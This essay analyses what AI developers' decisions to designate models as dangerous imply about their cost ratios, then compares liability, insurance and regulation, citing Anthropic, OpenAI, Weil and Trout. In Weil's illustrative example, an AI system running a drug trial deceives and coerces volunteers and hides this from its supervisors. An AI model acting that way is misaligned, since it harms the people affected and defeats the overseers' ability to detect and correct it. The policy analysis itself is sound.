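Developers do not publish the cost ratios they use, but their decisions are evidence about them. The optimal cutoff is 1/(1 + R), so somebody who is indifferent about designating a model at a probability of t acts as if

R = (1 − t)/t

A cutoff of 10% implies that a miss is 9 times as bad as an over-designation, and a cutoff of 1% implies that it is 99 times as bad. In the running case, the ratio is 50 for society but 8.3 for the developer, because the developer bears $5bn of the harm from a miss and $0.6bn of the loss from an over-designation.

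### The same inference in medicine

In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin use this inversion to judge medical tests. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This cutoff implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. To score a test for him, an analyst adds one point for each cancer it finds and subtracts a quarter of a point for each unnecessary biopsy. Repeating the calculation for other cutoffs shows which patients should use the test. Vickers and Elkin did this for models that predict whether prostate cancer has reached the seminal vesicles.

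The same method works for the AI test from the earlier examples, which is right 80% of the time. If 10% of models have the capability, following the test is better than designating every model or none when the cutoff is between 2.7% and 31%. A company that relies on this test alone therefore acts as if R is between 2.25 and 36. That range includes the developer's R of 8.3 but not society's 50.

Economists have applied similar reasoning to drug approval. US regulators usually want a trial in which an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, used data on each disease's burden to find the value of this error rate that would minimise expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer it was 23.9% to 27.8%, since dying patients lose little by trying a drug that doesn't work. For prostate cancer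 it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard is too lax for that disease.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) also calculated the cost ratio implied by a trial's design. By their formula, a trial with the usual 2.5% chance of passing an ineffective drug and a 90% chance of passing an effective one is optimal only if rejecting an effective drug is a third as bad as approving an ineffective one. They conclude that such trials suit only mild diseases.

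That result assumes that half of the drugs tested are effective. If only 10% are, the same trial implies that rejecting an effective drug is three times as bad as approving an ineffective one, so changing this assumption alone can reverse the conclusion. The implied ratio also rises from 0.21 to 0.57 when the trial is enlarged from 1,005 to 1,664 patients per group, although trial size should not affect how bad either mistake is.

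Regulators therefore probably never chose these ratios. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the usual error rates to quality control in manufacturing. The habit of using them remains strong. A commenter in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) noticed that the first approach in the agency's new guidance still calibrates a trial to its false positive rate. An AI company may also follow a rule without having compared the two errors.

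### What one decision can show

The man in the biopsy example revealed his exact cutoff by saying what he would do on either side of it. A company's decision usually reveals only a bound on its cutoff. If the company designates a model as dangerous at a probability of p, its cutoff is p or lower, so R is at least (1 − p)/p. If it declines, R is at most (1 − p)/p. A designation at 5%, for example, implies only that the ratio is at least 19, so it could be as high as 10,000 or more.

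Designations are most informative when the capability seemed unlikely. A company that designates at 90% probability shows only that it considers a miss at least a ninth as bad as an over-designation, which hardly anyone would dispute. Likewise, a refusal to designate is most informative when the capability seemed likely.

The probability in these formulas is the decision-maker's own estimate. Ziosi and colleagues find little stable scientific consensus about frontier AI, so an outsider's estimate may be very different. Suppose a company declines to designate a model because it puts the probability of danger at 3%, while an outside expert puts it at 30%. The expert would infer a cost ratio of at most 2.3 and might call the company callous. The company's own estimate implies only that the ratio is at most 32, so its mistake may have been to underestimate the danger.

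### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Two decisions made at the same time can give both an upper and a lower bound on the cost ratio. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under the less strict ASL-2. ASL-3 is a set of protections against theft of the model and its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The capability threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons.

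In its *System Card* (2025), Anthropic wrote of Opus 4 that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" and called its decision "precautionary" and "provisional". It wrote that Sonnet 4 "remained below the ASL-3 thresholds of concern". Jared Kaplan of Anthropic was a little more specific in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying that somebody could try to make a virus like the one that causes COVID and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

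None of these statements gives a probability, so the table shows what the two decisions would imply for several pairs of assumed probabilities.

| Assumed probability for Opus 4 | Assumed probability for Sonnet 4 | Implied R |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 19 to 32 |
| 5% | 1% | 19 to 99 |
| 30% | 1% | 2.3 to 99 |

The first row would exclude both of the running case's ratios (8.3 and 50), the second only 8.3, and the third neither. These ranges assume that the same ratio applied to both models, but H was probably larger for Opus 4 if it would have exceeded the threshold by more than Sonnet 4 would have.

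The safety margin in Anthropic's policy also gives some indication of R. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, a model had to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold to avoid the higher standard, so the company had to show that the capability was absent. Anthropic did not say how much confidence it required, but 95% would imply a cutoff of 5% and an R of 19, while 99% would imply a cutoff of 1% and an R of 99.

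Developers can also be cautious in choosing what evidence to consider. Anthropic's report to its decision-makers included scores for every version of the model it had tested during training, including some without any safety training. If including these scores raised the apparent probability from 5% to 15%, a company with a nominal cutoff of 15% would behave like one with a cutoff of 5%.

### OpenAI's ratings and Anthropic's later decisions

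OpenAI has also designated models on suspicion. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. If the probability that the model had High capability was 10%, the decision implies a cost ratio of at least 9. If the probability was 40%, the implied ratio is at least 1.5. Both probabilities are assumptions, since the word "precaution" is compatible with either.

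OpenAI's "cannot rule out" statement on Astra in August 2026, weeks before the Critical rating, is harder to interpret. Suppose the probability in August was 30%. If OpenAI was already applying every safeguard that a Critical rating requires, it had in effect designated the model, and its ratio was at least 2.3. If it was waiting for more evidence before applying them, its ratio was at most 2.3. OpenAI paused part of its training that month, but the Hugging Face breach may have been the reason.

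The September rating is weaker evidence, because OpenAI was more confident by then. If it was 80% sure, the rating implies only that R was at least 0.25.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, a higher one that concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. These two decisions don't put bounds on the same ratio, because a miss at CB-2 could do far more harm and the safeguards may cost more. If Anthropic was 95% sure about CB-1, that designation implies almost nothing about the ratio there. If it gave CB-2 a probability of 1%, its decision not to designate the model implies that it considers a miss there at most 99 times as bad as an over-designation. That ratio may be too low for a weapon that could kill millions, so it would be useful to know whether the probability was 1% or 0.01%.

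In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. If the probability that Opus 4.6 had crossed this threshold was 10%, and the probability that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold was also 10%, R was at most 9 for AI research and at least 9 for weapons.

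That comparison may be unfair to Anthropic. A designation would have required the company to identify the risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. If the report met most of those requirements, the company gave up little protection by declining, and we can infer little about R from its decision.

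### What hides the ratio

Suppose a developer leaves a model undesignated after 520 clean trials, and an unacceptable model would produce harmful output once in 100 prompts. In Kaur's example, with even prior odds, this decision implies a ratio of at most 14. If the developer instead started with a 10% probability that the model was unacceptable, the limit is 124. Outsiders who see the test result but not the developer's prior therefore cannot tell whether the developer ignores most of the harm or counts all of it.

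**Safeguards already built.** *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic decided after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 to prepare the ASL-3 protections for its next most advanced model, whether or not that model needed them. By the time the company decided whether to apply them to Opus 4, it had already done much of the work. The remaining drawbacks included what it called "moderate compute overhead" and some wrongly blocked requests.

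Suppose that $0.5bn of the developer's $0.6bn loss in the running case is the cost of building safeguards. Once it has spent that money, a needless designation costs it only another $0.1bn. Its stake in a miss rises from $5bn to $5.5bn, because the $5bn was net of the building cost. Its cutoff falls from 10.7% to 1.8%, and its ratio rises from 8.3 to 55, although it cares no more about the victims than before. Society's ratio also rises, from 50 to 101, so the developer is still too slow to designate. Comparing the developer's 55 with society's original 50 would wrongly suggest that it was serving everyone's interests.

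The earlier decision to build the safeguards would be better evidence of a company's values, because the company had not yet spent the money. But Anthropic did not give the cost or the probability it had in mind.

**The effectiveness of safeguards.** Better safeguards lower the cutoff, so two AI companies that value lives equally can have different ratios. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a drug that cuts a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the two events are equally bad, only patients with at least a 10% risk should take the drug. That cutoff implies a ratio of 9, even though a heart attack is no worse than the side effect.

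**Vague capability thresholds.** People can disagree about how much help is "significant", and a company can change or clarify what a threshold means. After readers pointed out an ambiguity, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that its threshold for AI research meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just doubling researchers' productivity. If a model has a 3% chance of doubling the rate of progress and a 30% chance of doubling productivity, a decision not to designate it implies a cost ratio of at most 32 under the first reading and at most 2.3 under the second.

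### How the 2026 policy rewrite changed the cost of a designation

A company can change its ratio by changing what a designation requires. Anthropic did this on a small scale days before it released Opus 4, when it stopped requiring the ASL-3 security standard to cover theft by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The narrower standard was easier to meet but offered less protection.

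Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy went much further. The earlier policy committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, so a designation meant waiting if the safeguards were not ready. Semafor reported that the rewrite dropped this pledge and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In April, the company clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it to.

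Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cost the developer $6bn in expectation, and that the safeguards need another three months. If a designation requires the developer to wait for them, it averts the whole $6bn but costs about $5bn in lost revenue, by the earlier estimate for a three-month delay. The developer's cutoff is then 5/6, or 83%, and its ratio is 0.2. If a designation instead requires only interim measures, which cost $0.1bn and avert a tenth of the harm ($0.6bn), the cutoff is 0.1/0.6, or 17%, and the ratio is 5.

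A developer may designate more models after such a change because designation has become less burdensome, not because the developer has become more careful. The change could still do some good. At a probability of 50%, the developer in this example would avoid a designation that forced it to wait, but would accept one that required interim measures and averted a tenth of the harm. The change helps only if the developer would have avoided designation under the stricter policy to escape the delay. If it would have kept its pledge at much lower probabilities, the stricter policy protected people far better.

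The rewrite may also make the ratio easier to infer, because it commits Anthropic to quantifying the risk across its deployed models in Risk Reports. The reports would help with this only if they separated the chance that a model has a capability from the chance that somebody will use that capability to do harm.

### Private ratio, social ratio or neither

The public record doesn't show the developers' private ratios or the social ratio. At most it gives bounds on whatever ratio the developers used, and even those bounds are hypothetical without the developers' probabilities.

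Outsiders could not infer a company's incentives from a published cutoff either. Suppose a company announced a cutoff of 10.7%, which implies a ratio of 8.3. It might have poor incentives and have counted only its own losses, as the developer in the running case does. Or it might have counted everybody's losses but expected a miss to cost the world $8.3bn instead of $50bn. A company might even designate at very low probabilities for selfish reasons, if customers took a designation as a sign of care.

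One way to tell whether a company counts only its own losses or everybody's would be to see what it does with its cutoff when its share of the harm rises but the total does not, for example when a new law makes it pay more damages. It should lower the cutoff if it counts only its own losses and keep it the same if it already counts everybody's. The comparison would work only if the company's tests, safeguards and capability thresholds did not change.

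To identify the ratio directly, outsiders would need the following for each decision:

- the probability that the decision-makers gave the capability before and after testing, including for models they did not designate
- the rules in force at the time, with the confidence needed to "rule out" a capability
- the cost of the safeguards, divided into money already spent and money the company could still save
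- the company's estimates of the total harm of a miss and the total loss from over-designation
- the part of each that it expected to bear itself.

The probabilities and rules would be enough to bound R. The cost of the safeguards would show how much of R comes from earlier spending. Only the estimates of total and private losses could show whose interests the company was counting.

Current disclosures fall far short of this standard. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes the cost ratio and the prior odds.

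A company that will not name its cutoff could still show how several possible cutoffs would classify its models. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* reports the correct and mistaken referrals per 1,000 heart patients at cutoffs from 5% to 30%. An AI company could list which of its models it would have designated at cutoffs of 1%, 5% and 20%. Among the models it released without designation, those with the highest probability of a dangerous capability would put the tightest upper bound on R.

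Companies have reasons to keep some of this private. Anthropic withheld details of its threat models to avoid encouraging misuse, and a written estimate that an undesignated model had a 5% chance of being dangerous would help anyone who later sued. Confidential review would avoid part of the problem. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee its safety decisions, has been able to request outside review of the Risk Reports and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. Those reviewers could check the probabilities and cost estimates and publish only the range of ratios these imply.

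## Liability and insurance as a way to close the gap

If a court would make a developer pay the victims of a missed capability, part of the harm to them becomes the developer's own loss. Liability therefore raises the developer's share of the harm, *a*, and lowers the developer's cutoff. The table shows how much the cutoff falls in the running case, where an over-designation costs the developer $0.6bn. The loss from a miss includes damages and anything else the developer would lose, such as customers.

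| Developer's expected loss from a miss | Its cutoff |
|---|---|
| $5bn (running case) | 10.7% |
| $20bn | 2.9% |
| $30bn | 1.96% |
| $50bn | 1.2% |

The developer's cutoff matches society's when a equals b. Since b is 0.6, the developer should lose bH, or $30bn of the $50bn harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would still ignore the $0.4bn that other people lose when it restricts a harmless model, so it would designate the capability as dangerous too readily, at probabilities between 1.2% and 1.96%. That mistake costs society at most about $0.4bn in expectation, far less than the opposite mistake, so a legislator who doesn't know b should worry more about setting damages too low.

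Subsidies could correct the remaining error. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that governments should reward the wider benefits of AI with grants, tax credits and prizes instead of excusing developers from paying for the harm they cause. If a subsidy paid the developer for everything others gain from its model, b would be 1. Damages of $50bn would then give the correct cutoff, and courts could award ordinary compensation without estimating b.

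All these amounts are expected values. If victims win only one case in five, courts must award $150bn for a $50bn harm to make the developer's expected payment $30bn.

### Strict liability and negligence

Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it was careless. In theory, a negligence rule can produce a better cutoff. The American judge Learned Hand's test sets the standard of care at the point where further caution would cost as much as the harm it prevents. For designation, this means comparing pH with (1 − p)L, so a court that applied the test perfectly would find a developer negligent for leaving a model undesignated when p was 1.96% or more. Below 1.96%, the developer would owe nothing and would have no reason to designate. At or above it, damages of $30bn or more would give it enough reason to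 designate. Damages of $50bn would therefore produce exactly the social cutoff, whereas under strict liability they produce a cutoff of 1.2%.

In practice, courts mostly compare a defendant's conduct with the best practice in its industry, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). If other developers designate a capability as dangerous only at a 10% probability, a developer that ignores a 5% probability may owe nothing. But following industry custom is not always a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the court found a breach of duty because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo.

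Under a negligence rule, a court would also have to work out what probability the developer should have assigned to the danger, and a developer that had tested very little would have few warnings in its files. Strict liability avoids this inquiry. Weil adds that it gives companies a reason to develop new safety measures, while a negligence rule rewards only those that are already standard.

### Weil's proposal

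Strict liability is the first part of Weil's plan. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he explains that courts would treat training and deploying advanced AI as "abnormally dangerous", a legal category that already carries strict liability. A judge would decide whether an activity belonged in the category, and a jury would set the damages.

He would also require developers to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company could not deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough capital instead. This would give a more cautious party a say in the decision and make the company pay for the risk from the first day.

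An insurance requirement based on a developer's own designations would discourage it from designating models. Suppose a developer has to buy an extra $0.2bn of insurance whenever it designates a model. Designation then costs it $0.2bn more whether or not the capability is present, and its cutoff in the running case rises from 10.7% to 14.3%. Basing the requirement on an outsider's measurements of the model's capability would avoid this effect.

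Some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, so victims could not collect full compensation. Weil would have courts charge the developer for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it, using *punitive damages*, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

His example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so total compensation is $10m. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1tn of harm on average. That is an expected harm of $2bn, which is split among the participants as punitive damages of $20m each.

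Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total expected harm that the company could compensate. EP is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving the expected injury also halves the risk, EP is 1. If it cuts the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all compensable injuries.

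In the drug trial, N is $2bn, CP/CT is 1/100, and the elasticities cancel because all the injuries have the same cause. Suppose instead that the system's deception injured half the participants, with an elasticity of 1, and an ordinary dosing error injured the other half, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6, so each deceived participant would receive $33.3m and each of the others $6.7m. The total would still be $2bn.

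CT causes a difficulty. The formula defines it as *expected* harm, but Weil later describes the jury's task as estimating how much harm the system actually did. The two can differ greatly. Suppose the system had only a 10% chance of injuring anyone in the trial. If the company pays $2bn whenever that happens, it expects to pay only $0.2bn when it decides to deploy, a tenth of the risk it creates. With CT at its expected value of $1m, each participant receives $200m, the total is $20bn, and the company expects to pay the correct $2bn. The awards grow quickly as near misses become rarer:

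| Chance of a near miss | Punitive damages that make the company expect to pay $2bn |
|---|---|
| 100% | $2bn |
| 10% | $20bn |
| 1% | $200bn |

A company that can raise $150bn could not pay the last of these.

### Objections to near-miss damages

Weil accepts that his plan works badly if developers expect few near misses. In the earlier example, where a miss has a 10% chance of causing a $500bn disaster, a developer with $150bn expects to pay $15bn, so awards for near misses have to add the other $15bn. If a miss also has a 50% chance of causing a smaller accident, an award of $30bn per accident is enough. If that chance is 5%, the award would have to be $300bn, but the developer could pay only half, and its cutoff would fall from 3.8% to just 2.6%. Weil sees no strong reason to expect near misses to be rare, and his insurance requirement would still apply if they were. But he told AXRP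 that insurance policies now tend to cover no more than around $10bn.

Another objection is that juries cannot estimate tiny probabilities. Weil replies that anyone who wants to reduce the risk, including a regulator, has to estimate it, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. His rules limit this advantage because N is the harm a reasonable person would have expected at the time of training or deployment. A jury may therefore use the failure only as evidence of what the company should have known then.

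He also argues that juries need only be right on average, because the amount companies expect to pay is what matters. This holds for awards that a company can afford. If juries are equally likely to award $20bn and $280bn, the average award is $150bn, but a company with $150bn will pay only $85bn on average. The estimates behind the awards could easily vary that much, since experts' forecasts of epidemics varied far more.

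American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the constitutional guarantee of due process limits how far they may exceed compensation. In the drug trial, they are 200 times the compensation. Weil points to some precedents for high multiples and says state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement. But a statute could not remove a constitutional limit, so the plan depends on courts accepting that a large risk justifies a large multiple.

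A company might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk, for example by checking the messages its system sends to volunteers. The elasticities are meant to discourage this by putting most of the damages on injuries whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. Using the expected value of CT also discourages it, because if the company halves the chance of a near miss and leaves N unchanged, the award for each near miss doubles and the company saves nothing. If juries use the actual harm instead, halving the chance halves the expected payment, and the company profits from hiding the danger. Weil concedes that even his formula fails if a company prevents all the small accidents.

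Liability is also less effective across borders. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, warns that developers may move to countries with laxer rules, and that victims may be unable to collect from a company with few assets in the victims' own country. If only residents of the home country could collect, and they bore 20% of the harm as in the earlier example, full liability would be $10bn and the developer's cutoff would be 5.7%. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.

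### A government insurer of last resort

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) argues that damages for near misses would send developers too weak a signal. Accidents that correlate with catastrophic risk may be hard to find, courts' estimates would be erratic, and a company might consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. He proposes that the government insure developers against disasters that private insurers won't cover, and charge them in advance.

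Developers would pay a fee each time they trained a model above a certain size. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely they were in a regular survey. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which respondents give their own answer and predict what others will say. The highest rewards go to answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If 30% of respondents put a risk above 1%, and respondents had predicted that only 15% would, that answer earns a reward. The government would spend part of the fees on safety research, adding more money to projects that many developers chose to support.

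Under this method, honesty is the best strategy only for respondents who expect most others to be honest, and developers have a reason to understate the risk. Trout proposes making independent experts the large majority of respondents, excluding a developer's answers from the calculation of its own fee, and fining collusion. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Even if it works, it only makes people report what they believe, and honest experts can still be wrong about a disaster that has never happened.

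A fee charged for a training run discourages risky training but leaves the cutoff at 10.7%, because the developer can't recover the fee later by designating the resulting model. To move the cutoff to 1.96%, the insurer would have to refund p × $25bn to a developer that designated, since the developer's $5bn stake in the running case falls short of the social stake by $25bn. If p were 5%, the refund would be $1.25bn. The insurer would therefore need its own estimate of p for each model.

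### When insurance makes companies safer

Private insurance can also make companies less careful, since the insurer pays for their accidents. In a 2025 paper, Trout examines when insurers prevent more harm than they encourage. He works for an AI insurance firm, which has an interest in the answer but did not fund the research.

He finds the most potential for insurance in rare catastrophes that hurt third parties, since customers have little reason to punish a company for those. Studies of pollution insurance broadly fit this pattern. Insurance sometimes increased the harm from frequent, minor pollution or reduced it only slightly, but it appears to have reduced the harm from catastrophes such as oil spills.

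Whether insurers close the gap depends on the market and the liability rule. Specialised insurers, especially *mutuals*, which are owned by their policyholders, do better than general ones. An insurer with little competition has more reason to pay for safety research, since rivals can't use the results to undercut it. Liability should also be clear and strict, because under a negligence rule an insurer can often save more by helping its clients avoid blame than by preventing accidents.

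Trout therefore rejects a requirement that many AI firms buy about $100m of general cover. He would instead make only the few leading developers buy policies of at least $2bn for named catastrophes, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. They could not use *captives*, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure. Insurers told him they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of that sum, but the market would probably fail above $500m. The government would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If the developers did not, it would threaten to make insurers cover them jointly at a higher price.

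If the annual premium were 10% of the cover, a $2bn policy would cost $200m a year. If the insurer waived the whole premium for a designated model, the developer's cutoff would fall from 10.7% to 7.1%, so discounts alone would not close the gap. An insurer could do more by refusing cover unless the developer adopted particular safeguards, since a developer without cover could not operate. But an outside insurer loses nothing when a harmless model is restricted, and a monopoly insurer might demand safeguards too readily. A mutual insurer is less likely to do this, because the developers who own it would pay for the safeguards.

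The hardest condition to meet is an accurate price. Trout's review of past catastrophes suggests that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have thought of but are badly surprised by others, as they were by the attacks of September 2001. He also finds that they have more trouble reducing losses from deliberate misuse, the most likely way for a dangerous biological capability to cause harm.

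### The nuclear precedent

The United States insures against enormous nuclear accidents through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires operators to carry insurance and limits their liability. According to Kierans and colleagues, the limit equals the most insurance the industry can obtain. Victims can expect prompt payment up to that amount, but the limit does not reduce the possible damage. Operators are also liable for harm that outsiders cause if the operators' security was inadequate. A similar rule for AI would make a developer with poor safeguards liable for a criminal's attack.

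A cap like this would weaken a developer's incentives considerably. In the example of the $500bn disaster, a developer with a $10bn cap would expect to pay only $1bn, and its cutoff would rise from 3.8% to 37.5%. A cap above $150bn would change nothing, since the developer couldn't pay more than that. Trout thinks a high cap would do little harm, because beyond some point larger damages no longer make companies safer.

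Weil opposes copying the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear liability, for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can enforce safety directly and use liability mainly to compensate victims. Because nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, Weil wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves.

The government's fees under the act did little for safety. As Trout explains in the 2024 paper, officials multiplied a plant's maximum power by a fixed number, so an operator could lower its fee only by building a smaller plant. His proposed fee for AI would increase with the computing power used in training, and would have the same fault unless it also reflected each developer's precautions. American Nuclear Insurers, the private insurer that has a monopoly on some of the required cover, did more for safety. Its nuclear engineers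 inspect plants, and it bases premiums partly on what they find.

### The Illinois liability shield

A bill in Illinois would have moved *a* in the other direction. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, and OpenAI supported it that April. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or by reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or $100m of computing. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* describes critical harms as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1bn of property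 damage.

Suppose that $3bn of the developer's $5bn stake in the running case is expected damages and the rest is lost business. The shield would remove the $3bn and raise the cutoff from 10.7% to 23%. The exception for recklessness might limit the increase. If courts considered it reckless to ignore a probability of 20%, the developer would again be liable at that point and the cutoff would be 20%. Publishing a protocol would not lower the cutoff unless it committed the developer to a lower one.

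Under the bill, a developer could also have owed compensation for $900m of property damage but nothing for $1.1bn, whereas damages usually rise with harm.

OpenAI told CBS News that it wanted a consistent safety framework across states, with penalties like those in California and New York for companies that broke the rules. Anthropic objected that a transparency law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and supported a rival bill that required independent audits and incident reports. A better argument for a shield than consistency is that developers already restrict too much where b is smaller than a, so lower damages would help. If b were 0.03 and a were 0.1, the right response would be to cut a to 0.03. A shield against nearly all damages for the largest disasters is a poor way to do this, because a is already smallest in those cases.

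The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate. On 22 May it went back to the Assignments committee, and BillTrack50 (2026) still listed it as in committee in July. Illinois instead enacted a law that requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

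### Proposals in Congress

Since September 2026, members of Congress have proposed several ways to increase developers' responsibility. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were discussing a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This resembles a negligence standard, but an official would enforce it before anyone was hurt. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft bill would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

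That last provision could matter more for liability than the duty itself. Weil told AXRP that judges sometimes read a regulatory law as replacing victims' right to sue, even when it does not say so. A federal law read this way would work like the Illinois shield. Weil recommends a clause that expressly preserves that right.

On 30 September, a bipartisan group of senators called for both the makers and the users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts proposed the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. If it raised the third parties' chance of success from one in five to two in five, a developer with $150bn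 in the example of the $500bn disaster would expect to pay $6bn instead of $3bn, and its cutoff would fall from 16.7% to 9.1%.

A New Jersey bill would apply strict liability to chatbots, but it concerns injuries to users, so it would do little for non-users, who suffer most when a dangerous capability is missed. Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026) reported on 10 November that neither house had passed it.

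The federal proposals were at an even earlier stage. Trahan's was still a draft when she announced it. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had not yet passed any AI law and would not meet again until after the November elections.

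## Mandated cutoffs, taxes and fines compared with liability

Courts make a developer pay only after a disaster, and only if victims sue. A government can act earlier by ordering developers to designate a capability as dangerous once the probability that it is dangerous reaches a set level, taxing undesignated releases, or attaching fines and subsidies to decisions that turn out badly. Any of these can lower the developer's cutoff to the socially optimal level. They differ in what the government has to know and in whether the developer still wants to find out what its model can do.

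### Shavell's tests for liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether companies could pay for all the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concludes that societies have, on the whole, chosen sensibly between the two by leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

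An AI developer knows its own model, while the government knows more about potential attackers. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) covers a similar case, in which the company observes one part of the harm and the regulator observes the other. Under liability, a company that underestimates the part it can't see takes too little care. For example, making a developer pay 60% of any harm would normally give it the social cutoff. But if it thinks attackers are a fifth as common as they really are, it acts as if H were $10bn and uses a cutoff of 9.1%.

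Ability to pay and the chance of escaping suit both favour regulation. In Shavell's model, a company takes as much care as if the harm were

q × min(h, y)

where h is the actual harm, y is the company's assets and q is the chance that it is sued. This is why the developer's cutoff stopped falling in the earlier example once the harm exceeded $150bn.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while a regulator must also examine harmless products. But few companies build frontier models, which limits the cost of regulation. If 20 models a year need testing at $100m each, the total is $2bn a year. In the running case, the expected loss to society from failing to designate a single model with a 7% chance of being dangerous is larger than that.

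These tests favour acting before release, at least for the largest harms, but a government can also combine regulation with liability. Shavell finds that a regulator can then set a laxer standard than it would without liability, because liability leads the more dangerous companies to take more care than the standard requires. This works only if liability is strong enough to make some companies exceed the standard. It could work for cyberattacks whose damage a developer can afford to pay for. For an epidemic that would bankrupt the developer many times over, the government has to rely almost entirely on the standard.

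### Three ways to reach 1.96%

In the running case, the developer loses $5bn from a miss and $0.6bn from an over-designation. The table shows how several instruments change those losses.

| Instrument | Developer's loss from a miss | Developer's loss from over-designation | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5bn | $0.6bn | 10.7% |
| Mandated cutoff | $5bn | $0.6bn | 1.96%, by order |
| Extra expected charge of $25bn for a miss | $30bn | $0.6bn | 1.96% |
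| Subsidy of $0.5bn for a designation that proves mistaken | $5bn | $0.1bn | 1.96% |
| Fine of $1.5bn for a miss | $6.5bn | $0.6bn | 8.5% |

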